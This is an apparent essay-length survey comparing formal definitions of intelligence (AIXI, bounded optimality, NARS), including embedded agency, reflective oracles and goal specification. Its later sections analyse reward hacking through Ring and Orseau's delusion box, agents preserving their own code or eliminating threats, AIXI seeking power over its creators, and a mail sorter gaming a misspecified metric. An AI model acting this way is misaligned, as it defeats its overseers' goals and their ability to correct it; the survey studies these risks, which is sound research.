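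Legg and Hutter's framework doesn't limit how long an agent can take to act. The agent and the environment take turns, as in a game of chess by post with no deadline. After the environment sends a percept, nothing else happens until the agent acts. Two computers that run the same program at different speeds therefore have the same agent function and exactly the same universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter do value fast learning. They note that trying a vast number of solutions may eventually work without requiring much intelligence, and conclude that an intelligent agent learns as quickly as the problem allows. But their formula measures this speed in cycles of interaction with the environment, so an agent can lose reward on each move it tries but loses nothing by considering a million moves before acting.

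A designer could repair this by giving every cycle a fixed length and treating silence as an action. The table shows when each computer would announce its move.

| Length of a cycle | Fast computer moves in cycle | Slow computer moves in cycle | Same agent function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As long as the player needs | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| One day | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| One minute | 1 | 876 | No |
| One second | 53 | 52,522 | No |

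If each cycle lasts one minute, chess with a three-minute limit is a computable environment like any other, and a slow computer loses reward in it. The loss can be large. In Legg and Hutter's example of an environment that rewards alternating between two actions, the reward available in cycle k is 2⁻ᵏ. Each idle cycle halves the remaining reward, so an agent that spent its first ten cycles thinking would lose 99.9% of the total.

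The environment's clock can make a separate time limit unnecessary, but only after someone chooses how long a cycle lasts, which the formula does not specify. The score would then apply to a program running on a particular machine, which is how Russell sets up the problem.

Legg and Hutter also suggest bringing time into a practical test, by replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Leonid Levin's Kt complexity. This adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

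Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p) : U(p) = x }

where t(p) is the number of steps that program p takes. A 20-bit program that runs for 2⁴⁰ steps gets a total of 60, while a 30-bit program that runs for 2¹⁰ steps gets 40 and so counts as simpler. This makes the complexity computable, but it applies to the programs that describe environments. It takes no account of how long the agent thinks, and would still give our two chess computers the same score.

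### What timed tests show

Wang thinks ordinary usage is on his side. As far as he knows, every intelligence test has a time limit, whether explicit or implicit.

A test might have a time limit only for practical reasons. Examiners often allow extra time to candidates whose disability makes them write slowly, which suggests that they don't regard all slowness as a lack of intelligence. Francis Galton's early tests measured reaction times, among other things, but Binet preferred more complex tasks, and his results predicted how well children did at school. However, a statement signed by 52 experts, which *Universal Intelligence* quotes, includes the ability to "learn quickly" in its definition of intelligence. The international chess federation rates skill at different speeds, giving players separate ratings for standard, rapid and blitz games.

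Timed tests therefore show that people expect an intelligent answer within a reasonable time, but not that a system must be short of time to be intelligent, as Wang's definition requires.

He has a better argument about why psychologists rarely mention resources. They developed the concept of intelligence to compare people, who all have limited time and memory, so they didn't need to mention those limits. The limits must be stated when the comparison includes machines. This weakens Legg and Hutter's case, because they built their definition from psychologists' definitions and carried over the omission.

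Improving the chess program gives a stronger reason to count time. Alpha-beta pruning, a standard technique, skips lines of play that can't affect the choice of move. For example, if one reply to a move wins the program's queen, the program doesn't need to check whether another reply is even worse. In the best case, when the program examines the strongest moves first, it needs to check only 35³ + 35² − 1 = 44,099 sequences instead of 53 million. The slow computer could then find an equally good move in 44 seconds, slightly sooner than the fast computer with the original program. Most people would call the new program cleverer, but Legg and Hutter's formula scores the two programs the same because it assumes the environment waits for each action, however long the program takes.

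A definition can also go wrong by counting every resource that helps. *“Intelligence” vs. other capabilities and resources*, a forum comment, objects to Legg and Hutter's informal definition on the grounds that a billion dollars would greatly increase someone's ability to achieve goals without making them more intelligent. The formula can avoid this problem by treating money as part of the environment, so that every agent starts an environment with the same amount of money. A processor is harder to place because it is part of the agent. Someone who treats it like money would compare the two chess computers on equal hardware and find them equal.

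### A perfect player on a poor machine

Russell's standard, bounded optimality, does compare programs on equal hardware. Neither computer met it before the improvement, because a better program was available.

Suppose a designer finds the best program for the slow computer and copies it to the fast one. The program wins more games there, but some of its shortcuts save time the fast computer doesn't need to save, and a different program would win even more. The scores below are invented.

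| Computer | Expected score per game | Best possible score on that machine | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Fast | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

Russell's standard compares a program with the best one possible on the same computer. The slow computer's program therefore meets the standard and the fast computer's does not, even though the fast computer gets better results. A pocket calculator running the best program possible for it would also meet the standard.

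Ranking different machines therefore requires another measure. Russell's theory already has one, the value V of an agent function, which in this example is the expected score. The fast computer ranks first on V. Someone choosing a chess computer needs V because it measures how well the program and machine perform together. The shortfall measures how well the program uses the machine, which is what someone writing the program needs to know. I would not call a system more intelligent just because its shortfall is smaller, so bounded optimality works better as a standard for design than as a scale of intelligence.

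Wang's objection that Russell only selects from a given set of programs is weak, because the set includes programs that learn. He also objects that Russell relies on complexity theory, which he thinks can't handle processes that never repeat exactly. But bounded optimality is defined by average results, and a player can have an average score without playing the same game twice. Only the asymptotic version uses the methods of complexity theory, and these can handle some systems that change with use. For example, a splay tree is a data structure that is rearranged after every lookup, so the same request may take a different amount of time when it is repeated. Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan proved in 1985 that over a long series of requests, the average time grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. Nobody has a comparable theorem for NARS, whose tasks are far more varied, so the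 difficulty Wang describes is real in practice, though it isn't a barrier in principle.

### One scale, or many comparisons

On Hutter's scale, every agent has a score and AIXI has the highest. This follows a common strategy in philosophy, in which theorists describe an ideal agent and then judge real ones by how closely they approximate it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* compares this strategy to leaving friction out of an introductory model in physics. An ideal agent, for instance, has no inconsistent beliefs. Christopher Cherniak calculated that checking 140 independent beliefs for consistency could involve about 1.4 × 10⁴² combinations, which would take a very fast supercomputer 20 billion years. Nobody can meet the ideal, but an adult who checks some beliefs may still be more rational than a child who checks hardly any.

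Critics reply that physicists who leave friction out of a model add it back later, while philosophers often treat their idealized account of rationality as final. In chess, for example, perfect play is a useful standard for judging moves, but a player with three minutes should not try to search every line to the end.

Genewein and colleagues accept that AIXI can only be approached from below. They use it to describe the greatest possible data efficiency, meaning the most an agent can get out of a given amount of experience. AIXI doesn't limit how much an agent can work out in a given time, so for that they turn to other limits, such as the speed of light, the energy computation needs and the difficulty of certain problems. Some experiments also take a fixed time however fast the experimenter thinks.

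Their account of superintelligence does count time. They describe a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem, using the technology of 2010. The technology is limited to that date so that the experts can't build a superintelligence first and have it do the work. The system should also finish at least ten times sooner. Legg and Hutter both co-wrote the paper, so their informal description of intelligence now includes speed, although their formula does not.

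Ability does not rise in proportion to computing power. When our chess program checks every sequence of moves, a thousandfold increase in speed lets it look only about two half-moves further ahead. With the best possible pruning, the same increase lets it look almost four further. Genewein and colleagues note more generally that brute-force search fails in nearly all realistic domains, and that most progress comes from searching more efficiently.

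Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a system's problem-solving ability at time t, S(t), from the rate at which that ability improves, S′(t). He calls S(t) "skill" and considers S′(t) closer to intelligence. A chess program whose rating stays at 2,400 has more skill than one that climbs from 1,000 to 1,600, but on this view the second program is more intelligent.

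Our two computers never learn, so S′(t) is zero for both and Wang would call what they do computation. If they learned equally well from each game, the fast one could play a thousand practice games against itself while the slow one played one, so it would improve a thousand times faster per day but no faster per game. Wang counts efficient use of time and memory towards intelligence, but doesn't settle whether a faster chip makes the same design more intelligent.

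He also doubts that all systems can be ranked on one scale. Even among versions of NARS, he expects only a partial order, where some pairs can't be ranked because each version does better in different environments. A system's "IQ" could be the percentage of comparable systems that it beats, but this score would change whenever someone built a new one. The scale would have no fixed maximum, and AIXI could not be placed on it.

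### Whether superintelligence would be different in kind

Wang describes an adaptive system as one whose S′(t) stays roughly constant because its basic learning mechanism hardly changes. In a superintelligence, both S(t) and S′(t) would keep rising. He considers this only a theoretical possibility. In his earlier article, he says that beings whose principles were completely beyond our understanding would be better called "artificial gods".

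A system that learns at a constant rate can still leave people far behind. If a person gains one unit of skill a year for 50 years, a system that gains one a day will match that total in 50 days and keep improving.

Wang's argument doesn't conflict with Genewein and colleagues' idea of superintelligence, because their superintelligence would not be one of Wang's gods. They place it on the same continuum as human intelligence and stress that it would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They expect it to obey the same mathematical and physical limits as everything else.

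The real disagreement is about self-improvement. Wang says nobody can usefully discuss an AI improving its own intelligence until "improving intelligence" has a fairly clear meaning, but he gives it one in a later paper, a rising S′(t). Genewein and colleagues have this in mind when they consider AI systems that speed up AI research, which produces better systems that speed it up further. They think such growth would eventually slow down, as it does in other finite systems, but that nobody knows when. Wang's definition gives no reason to expect the slowdown before machines have far surpassed people.

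## What the definitions assume about the world

Whether a decision is good depends on the agent's world, so each definition of intelligence has to assume something about that world. Russell, Hutter and Wang make very different assumptions. All three also describe an agent as taking in percepts and sending out actions as if it were separate from its world, although every real machine is part of the world it acts in.

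### What an agent can expect

Russell and Subramanian's designer starts with a list of possible environments and a probability for each. In the mail-sorting simulation, the designer knew the pattern of arrivals. If a postal strike changes that pattern, a different program may be best, and a designer who never thought of a strike can't have prepared for one.

Hutter assumes only that some computer program generates the percepts, and the universal prior replaces the designer's probabilities. The program has to stay the same, but the world it generates can change its behaviour. Suppose the nearest car has come from the left at every crossing so far. One program continues this pattern forever, and another switches to the right after 1,000 crossings. The second is about 10 bits longer because it has to specify the number 1,000, so AIXI gives the first about 1,000 times as much weight. If the next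 car after those 1,000 crossings comes from the right, AIXI immediately discards the first program.

Wang assumes only that the future will resemble the past, without assuming a probability distribution. Nobody can guarantee this resemblance, or even that it is probable. This is the weakest of the three assumptions, and the least can be proved from it. Russell can show that a best program exists and Hutter can show that predictions converge, but Wang has no comparable theorem.

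Hutter's assumption could still be false. Genewein and colleagues mention the physicist Roger Penrose, who has proposed that understanding consciousness may require new physics that no computer can simulate. If he is right, an environment that contains people might not be computable. Hutter's theorems would not cover an uncomputable environment, although AIXI might still predict it fairly well.

### Whether AIXI can change its environment

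Wang objects that if the environment is a computable probability distribution, an agent's actions can change its rewards but not the environment itself. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) similarly criticizes Legg and Hutter's framework because the agent can only discover how its environment behaves and respond to it.

Taken literally, this is a mistake. In Hutter's framework, an environment μ gives the probability of the next percept after the whole history, including every past action:

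μ(eₜ, given a₁e₁ a₂e₂ … aₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁ aₜ)

Here eₜ is the percept and aₜ the action in cycle t. Suppose an agent earns a reward whenever it crosses a bridge, and it can also burn the bridge down. A program for this environment could be "crossing earns 1 if the agent has never burned the bridge, and 0 otherwise". The same program describes the environment before and after the bridge burns.

If the environment contains a general-purpose computer that the agent can program, the agent can make it behave in any way a program can specify. The agent can change everything except the underlying law, just as people can burn bridges but can't alter the chemistry of fire.

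Legg and Hutter defend their assumption by pointing out that standard physics contains no uncomputable laws. Wang's stronger point is that physics gives us descriptions of the world, not the world itself. Wang adds that an intelligent system needs to generalise and form abstractions, which produce several descriptions that don't exactly agree.

A sailor, for example, might have a printed tide table and a detailed simulation of the sea. Suppose the simulation gives each observed water level a probability of 0.5, while the vaguer table gives it 0.1. After ten observations, the odds have moved towards the simulation by a factor of 5¹⁰, or about 10 million. AIXI would soon base its predictions almost entirely on the simulation. But the sailor would be right to keep using the table, because it gives a good enough answer in seconds.

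This doesn't refute Hutter, who only needs some program to give the right probabilities for percepts and doesn't have to claim that the program is the world. But it limits what the designer of a finite machine can learn from AIXI, because AIXI has unlimited computing power and never has to use a rough description to save time.

### Outside the world, looking in

An embedded agent is part of the environment it acts in, and that environment carries out the agent's computations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) contrasts such agents with "dualistic" ones like AIXI, which interact with their environment only through fixed channels. An embedded agent is smaller than its world and made of the same kind of parts. It can therefore improve itself by changing its parts, but the world may also contain copies of it, which makes it hard to say where its inputs and outputs begin.

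Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches a screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can rewrite the player's mind.

AIXI can't model itself as part of the world, because its hypotheses cover only environments that a computer can simulate, and no computer can run AIXI. A program that simulated a world where an AIXI agent's actions affect what happens would have to compute those actions. No program can, so in general such a world is not among AIXI's hypotheses.

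Limiting the agent's computing power doesn't remove the problem. An agent that checks every environment program that runs for up to a million steps needs far more than a million steps itself, so a program simulating a world that contains this agent would run too long to be among those it checks.

The same difficulty appears in simple games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) considers two players who repeat this game forever. Each believes that the other's strategy is to cooperate until some fixed round, or until its opponent defects, and then to defect forever. The best response to this belief is a strategy of the same kind,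 so both players can be right about each other.

If the players also consider "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer among the strategies they consider. Leike and colleagues say this is typical, because an agent that makes the best use of its beliefs usually has to be more powerful than anything it has beliefs about.

### Meeting a copy

Suppose two AIXI agents play matching pennies, where each shows heads or tails. Agent A wins if the coins match, and agent B wins if they differ. Each agent benefits from predicting the other, but neither has a hypothesis that exactly describes its opponent, so the usual guarantee that predictions converge doesn't apply.

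In this game, two agents that never randomise can't both predict each other correctly and respond in the best way. If B knew that A would show heads, B would show tails. But if A knew that, A would show tails too, and B's prediction would be wrong. They could both be right if each showed heads half the time at random, but AIXI has no reason to randomise unless it values two actions exactly equally.

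Simulating the opponent doesn't help either. As *Reflective Oracles* (2015) points out, if program A runs program B to see what it will do, and B runs A for the same reason, neither finishes.

### Damage to the agent's own hardware

AIXI's equation takes the maximum over actions in every future cycle, so AIXI plans as if it will always choose the best action. This is a bad assumption if something might damage the machine it runs on.

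Suppose a robot can take a safe route or a shortcut through a strong magnetic field. The shortcut earns 1 extra point but scrambles the robot's memory. The robot then chooses between two buttons ten times, earning 1 point for each correct choice. An undamaged robot always chooses correctly, while a scrambled one chooses at random.

| Plan | Points for the route | Points for the ten choices | Total |
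|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Shortcut, if the robot expects to keep choosing well | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Shortcut, as it really turns out on average | 1 | 5 | 6 |

A robot that plans like AIXI takes the shortcut and loses 4 points on average. AIXI can consider worlds in which the buttons stop working properly after the field, and one of these gives the correct total of 6. It can also consider worlds in which all reward stops. But it can't represent the real cause, which is that the field changes how the robot chooses. Even if it saw other robots lose their memories in the field, it would have to treat its own case as a separate fact about its buttons.

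### Letting the world run the agent

The most radical repair removes the boundary between agent and environment. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) proposed what they call the first formal measure of intelligence for fully embedded agents. They first let the agent and the environment share memory, so that the environment can alter the agent, and then let the environment carry out all of the agent's computations.

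In this framework, πₜ stands for the entire agent at step t, and the world turns it into a new agent πₜ₊₁. The value of the sequence so far is

V(π₁…πₜ) = Σ ρ(πₜ₊₁, given π₁…πₜ) × [γₜ₊₁ × u(π₁…πₜ₊₁) + V(π₁…πₜ₊₁)]

summed over every possible next agent. Here ρ is the probability that the world produces that agent, u is the utility of the sequence, and γ is the weight given to each step. The best agent is the starting program π₁ with the highest value, up to some maximum length. For the robot near the magnetic field, ρ would give a high probability to a scrambled successor, so a starting program that took the shortcut would get a low value.

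The formula defines the best embedded agent but gives a designer little help in finding one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes Orseau and Ring's admission that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", where ρ amounts to the laws of our universe, and adds that their framework has no method for estimating ρ from observations. The framework folds percepts and actions into the changes from one agent to the next, so it lacks the history that AIXI learns from. Wyeth and Hutter think the framework captures all the problems of embeddedness but makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

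An agent that sees its future versions as part of the world can also have problems reasoning about them. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied this in a working paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises. In one model based on formal logic, a naive design allows the agent to put off an important task forever.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

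A less drastic repair keeps percepts and actions but enlarges the set of hypotheses to include the agent. This repair uses an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program T output 1 with probability greater than p?", where T may consult the same oracle while it runs.

The oracle may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p, which resolves an apparent paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's output is more likely to be 1 than 0, then does the opposite of what the oracle predicts. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so the oracle is wrong either way. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly p, here 1/2, and neither answer is false.

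*Reflective Oracles* proved that an oracle with consistent answers to all such questions exists. Leike and colleagues then showed how to approximate one. Their algorithm assigns rough answers to the first k questions, runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check for contradictions, and then moves on to k + 1 questions with more precise answers. If it can't extend its answers without a contradiction, it backtracks. Each answer eventually stops changing, though nobody can tell when it has.

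This solves what game theorists call the grain-of-truth problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players in an endlessly repeated game will come close to a Nash equilibrium if each starts by giving some positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others will actually do. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. The problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about which strategies in the set the other players will use. Leike and colleagues proved that the strategies a program can compute with a reflective oracle form such a set. It includes every computable strategy, along with the strategies of AIXI-like agents that have beliefs about one another.

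A grain of truth does not guarantee good play when the agents don't know what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies. Player A repeats heads, heads, tails, while player B always shows heads, so A wins two-thirds of the time. Both could do better, but each has a dogmatic prior that makes changing look too risky. Agents that sample their hypotheses at random avoid this problem. In any computable game, even if they don't know the rules, the probability that each plays within ε of its best response approaches 1 over time.

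*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) proved that ordinary Bayesian agents also approach equilibrium in a known repeated game, which the 2016 paper had suggested but not proved. If two such agents play matching pennies and care almost entirely about the current round, they eventually show heads about half the time.

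Earlier theorems had seemed to rule this out. John Nachbar proved that no set of strategies can meet four conditions at once, and the oracle-based set avoids his result by failing the one called "purity". Purity requires every randomising strategy to have a deterministic counterpart that only takes actions the original has a reasonable chance of taking. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy with no such counterpart. It works through a list of all programs, and at step t it uses the oracle to find what program t would do and does the opposite, so every deterministic program acts differently from it at some step.

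The main drawback is that all the players have to use the same oracle. Different reflective oracles can break ties in different ways, so agents with different oracles might not predict each other correctly. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind.

### Agents that predict their own actions

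An embedded agent could also predict its own actions, just as it predicts its percepts. The simplest version, which Wyeth and Hutter call "joint AIXI", applies a universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but nobody had analysed it in detail.

Wyeth and Hutter found that joint AIXI's predictions can fail in a very simple environment, where each percept just repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the agent never reliably learns this rule, because its prior also has to account for the actions, which can be too complicated for any program to generate. If the agent rescales its probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1, it learns to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. Nobody knows whether this extends to environments that involve chance. The failure may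 never happen in practice, since Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose the actions, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself.

In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues presented a more ambitious framework, Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence. Each of its hypotheses is a "universe" that includes the agent. The agent's actions are therefore evidence about the world, particularly about other agents that resemble it.

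This changes how an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. With the earlier scores, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so standard game theory recommends it. But suppose an agent thinks there is a probability p that the other player will make the same choice. Its expected scores are

cooperate: 3p

defect: 1 × p + 5 × (1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better if p is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. For an exact copy, p is 1, so the agent cooperates and gets 3 points instead of 1. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a preference for simple universes leads agents to expect such similarities, because a program that describes two similar agents can be shorter than one that describes two different agents.

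If these agents have a grain of truth, they provably approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs. Those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never tries. The framework also relies on evidential decision theory, which tells an agent to choose the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theorists object that choosing to cooperate does not cause the other player to cooperate.

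Genewein and colleagues think the framework addresses both of AIXI's problems, that AIXI is absent from its own hypotheses and that it cannot consider other AIXI agents. This is fair mathematically, but the universal version depends on reflective oracles, so it is no closer than AIXI to being a program someone could run.

Self-prediction could also help with damaged hardware. A robot that predicts its later choices, instead of assuming they will be the best available, could foresee that the magnetic field will make it press buttons at random. It would then value the shortcut at 6 and take the safe route. But it would first need some evidence of what magnetic fields do to robots like itself.

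*The World Is Bigger!* (2025) models the environment as a universal computer that simulates the agent as one of its computations. It uses this same computer as the reference machine for measuring complexity, which removes the arbitrary choice of machine in Legg and Hutter's measure. However, anyone who wanted to calculate a complexity would have to know how the world computes.

### How Russell and Wang fare

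Orseau and Ring group Russell's bounded optimality with Legg and Hutter's measure as theories of agents that face an external world. This is correct for the formal definition, because Russell and Subramanian derive the agent function from the program and the machine alone, so nothing in the environment can damage either one.

But Russell's approach is easier to repair than Hutter's, because the designer compares the programs from outside, so a program doesn't need a hypothesis about itself. To allow for copies, the designer could test each program in a world that contains another machine running the same program. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a program that always cooperates would score 3 and one that always defects would score 1, so the designer would choose the cooperator without settling the dispute between evidential and causal decision theory. To allow for damage, the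 designer could simulate the machine as part of the world and see which programs avoid the magnetic field. A real machine can hold only finitely many programs, so one of them would still be best. Orseau and Ring's formula similarly selects a starting program of limited length, which the world then runs. Both approaches require someone to know the world well enough to work out what will happen to the machine.

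Wang's reasoner, NARS, avoids the paradoxes for a different reason. Its design doesn't assume a complete list of hypotheses, which would have to include NARS itself. It could store beliefs about itself in the same form as its beliefs about ravens. If it believed that magnetic fields scramble computers and that it was a computer, it could deduce that a magnetic field would scramble it. Two copies that tried to predict each other would not get stuck forever, because each divides its time among many tasks and acts on the best answer it has so far.

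Those answers might be poor, though, and two copies playing matching pennies might mispredict each other indefinitely. Wang's own formula, A = F(P), also assumes a boundary between the system and its world. If a magnetic field scrambled the built-in rules of inference in NARS, F would no longer describe what the system does.

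## Where the goals come from

A definition of intelligence as making the best decisions needs a standard of success, because a chess program that always looks for the fastest way to lose is excellent if the aim is to lose. Russell leaves the standard to the designer, and Hutter makes it part of what the agent perceives. Wang's system starts with separate goals and derives more from them.

### Utility, reward and derived goals

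In Russell and Subramanian's model, the utility function lies outside the agent. The agent's program may contain a copy of it but doesn't have to. The mail sorter, for instance, doesn't need to represent the aim of getting letters into the right bins. Its designer has that aim and looks for the program that best achieves it. Even a deadline is mainly part of the utility function, because an agent can still act after it but gains nothing by doing so.

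In Hutter's AIXI, the standard for success comes as a numerical reward in each percept. A trainer could use rewards to teach AIXI chess one month and navigation the next without changing its program. But AIXI perceives only the number, not what the trainer meant it to represent.

Wang's online book *A General Theory of Intelligence* distinguishes original goals, which come from outside the system, from the goals the system derives from them. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) gives an example. NARS is told that Michael sold a car and then got rich. From this single case, it forms the belief that people who sell a car get rich, with a confidence of 0.31. When it is given the goal of being rich, with a confidence of 0.9, it derives the goal of selling a car, with a confidence of 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.28.

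Goals can conflict, so NARS doesn't act on each one as soon as it derives it. It gives every event a "desire-value", which is the truth-value of the statement that the event is desirable, and combines the evidence from all the goals it has considered. Only events with high desire-values become goals that it pursues. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* adds "anti-goals", which are outcomes to avoid. In its experiment, a minimal system pressed or didn't press a button at random for 80 cycles, then acted on its own conclusions for another 80. In the cases where it could get hurt, the losses almost stopped in the second half. The experiment tracked reward to measure performance, but reward didn't define the system's goals or anti-goals.

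NARS does calculate one overall number, a running measure of how closely recent events have matched its desires. It uses this number to adjust priorities, which gives it a "pleasure-seeking" tendency that a designer can strengthen or weaken. Wang and colleagues describe this as a "meta-task". Unlike AIXI, NARS does not choose each action to maximise a total.

### The delusion box

An agent that maximises a percept can succeed by controlling the percept. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, formalise this with a "delusion box" between the agent and the rest of its environment. When the environment sends an observation o, the agent receives d(o), where d is a program the agent chooses. At first, d leaves observations unchanged. Each action the agent takes has two parts, a program for the box and an ordinary action in the world.

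Suppose the agent assigns probability p to having such a box. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent expects an average of r̄ if it has the box but doesn't use it.

1. If the agent programs the box to show a reward of 1, it gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't. The plan is therefore worth at least p.
2. If the agent doesn't use the box, it gets r̄ if the box exists and at best 1 if it doesn't. This plan is worth at most p × r̄ + (1 − p).
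3. The first plan is certainly better once p is greater than p × r̄ + (1 − p), which simplifies to

p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an honest average of 0.5 will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If the honest average is 0.9, it needs to be 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident, which AIXI might never do. An agent that did explore enough could collect perfect rewards while leaving the letters it should be sorting unsorted.

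Replacing reward with a goal doesn't help if the agent judges the goal by its observations alone. Ring and Orseau also consider an agent that earns utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal. The utility halves with every step the agent takes. If actually reaching the goal takes 10 steps but 3 fake observations would satisfy it, the agent will use the box if it thinks the chance that the box exists is above 2³⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 128. An agent that wants to predict its percepts will also use the box, to make them predictable.

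The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge. It learns nothing about the world from observations it has written itself, so it has no reason to keep using the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best basis for general AI, but most people want a machine to do more than learn.

A deluded agent may still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau next consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. An agent with a constant reward of 1 can't gain any more, but it would lose that reward if something turned it into an agent that switched the box off. They argue that, in a simple case, the best reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to preserve its own code. An agent with a goal might first make itself safe, by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats, and then use the box.

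Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not full proofs. According to the wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, which Hutter co-wrote, accepts that AIXI can't be made to solve arbitrary tasks because it would eventually hijack its rewards.

The box also causes trouble for Legg and Hutter's measure, which counts the reward that reaches the agent. The world and the box together form a computable environment like any other, and in it an agent that deceives itself scores higher than one that does the work. Russell's standard gives the opposite result for the mail sorter, because the sorter's utility depends on where the letters go.

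### Valuing the world instead of the signal

One reply to Ring and Orseau is to define utility over the state of the world. The agent can't observe this state directly, so Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes that it learn a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from what the model implies about the world. Similarly, a person who cares about their dogs can believe that the dogs are happy in the kitchen without seeing them, and wouldn't be satisfied by a film of happy dogs.

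Hibbard's first example is a world with three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. The agent observes s and v but not r, and earns 1 point whenever it sets its switch to match r. Since r always takes the value that s had one step earlier, an agent that watches s can match r every time. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that s has a 1% chance of taking the wrong value at each step.

This agent can also overwrite its observations. If it did so for 70 steps, it would miss any random changes, and its guess about r would be right only about 72% of the time. Its model predicts this loss of accuracy, which would make the agent worse at getting what it wants, so it leaves its observations alone.

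Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove the approach works in general. In a world without chance, an agent that had learned a perfect model would have no further reason to look at anything. The designer also has to describe the goal before the agent has learned its model. In one example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent has to find something in its model that fits. A goal such as keeping John Smith healthy would require it to recognise both John Smith and health. Hibbard thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write such descriptions, but the method can't work in an arbitrary environment, which AIXI is supposed to handle.

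The goals in Wang's system, NARS, are closer to Hibbard's than to Hutter's because they are statements such as "the door is open". But NARS uses its own experience to evaluate whether a statement is true. If it hadn't learned that a doctored camera provides no evidence about doors, it could still treat a picture of an open door as achieving the goal.

### AIXI without rewards

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, published in December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's total reward with a utility function of the whole history of actions and percepts. They do this partly for safety. They think the original AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense no matter what rewards its creators gave it, so Wyeth and Hutter want users to be able to specify the agent's goals.

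Because the history includes actions, someone could define the utility function u to give no credit for observations the agent had faked. But they would still have to express "John Smith is healthy" as a function of streams of actions and percepts, and the theory doesn't explain how.

Some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 10 is worth 0.9 and pressing at step 100 is worth 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, yet an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function to be continuous, so that a long enough opening stretch of a history determines its utility almost completely. They prove that a best policy then exists.

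Another problem is that some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing percepts. One interpretation is that the agent dies, so u has to assign a value to the unfinished history. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter studied this interpretation in 2016 and found that agents with only negative rewards become suicidal. The other interpretation is that the program has failed to predict what comes next, so the agent doesn't know how the history continues. For this case, Wyeth and Hutter explore a cautious rule that values an unfinished history by its worst possible continuation.

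The choice can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, action 1 always earns 1 point. Action 2 earns 2 points, but half the time the program stops before the points arrive. The first step's reward is weighted by one half, and the weight halves with each later step. The only possible rewards are 1 and 2, so the worst continuation earns 1 point per step.

| Policy | Value if stopping means death | Value if stopping means ignorance |
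|---|---|---|
| Always choose action 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always choose action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

An agent that fears death chooses action 1, while an agent that assumes the worst about an unknown future chooses action 2. If 0 were also a possible reward, the worst continuation would earn 0 and the two columns would match. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that programs tend to stop at death, but they concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

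### When the stated goal is wrong

An agent that never deceives itself can still pursue the wrong goal. Everitt and Hutter (2018) list misspecified rewards and delusion boxes as separate ways a reward-driven agent can go wrong.

Suppose the mail sorter's designer scores it by how many letters it clears per minute and forgets to count whether they go in the right bins. A mediocre program reads each letter and clears 6 a minute, nearly all correctly. A better program finds that it can clear 60 a minute by dropping them all into the nearest of 100 bins, which is correct for only about 0.6 letters a minute. The second program scores ten times higher on the stated objective, though it puts only about a tenth as many letters where the designer wanted them.

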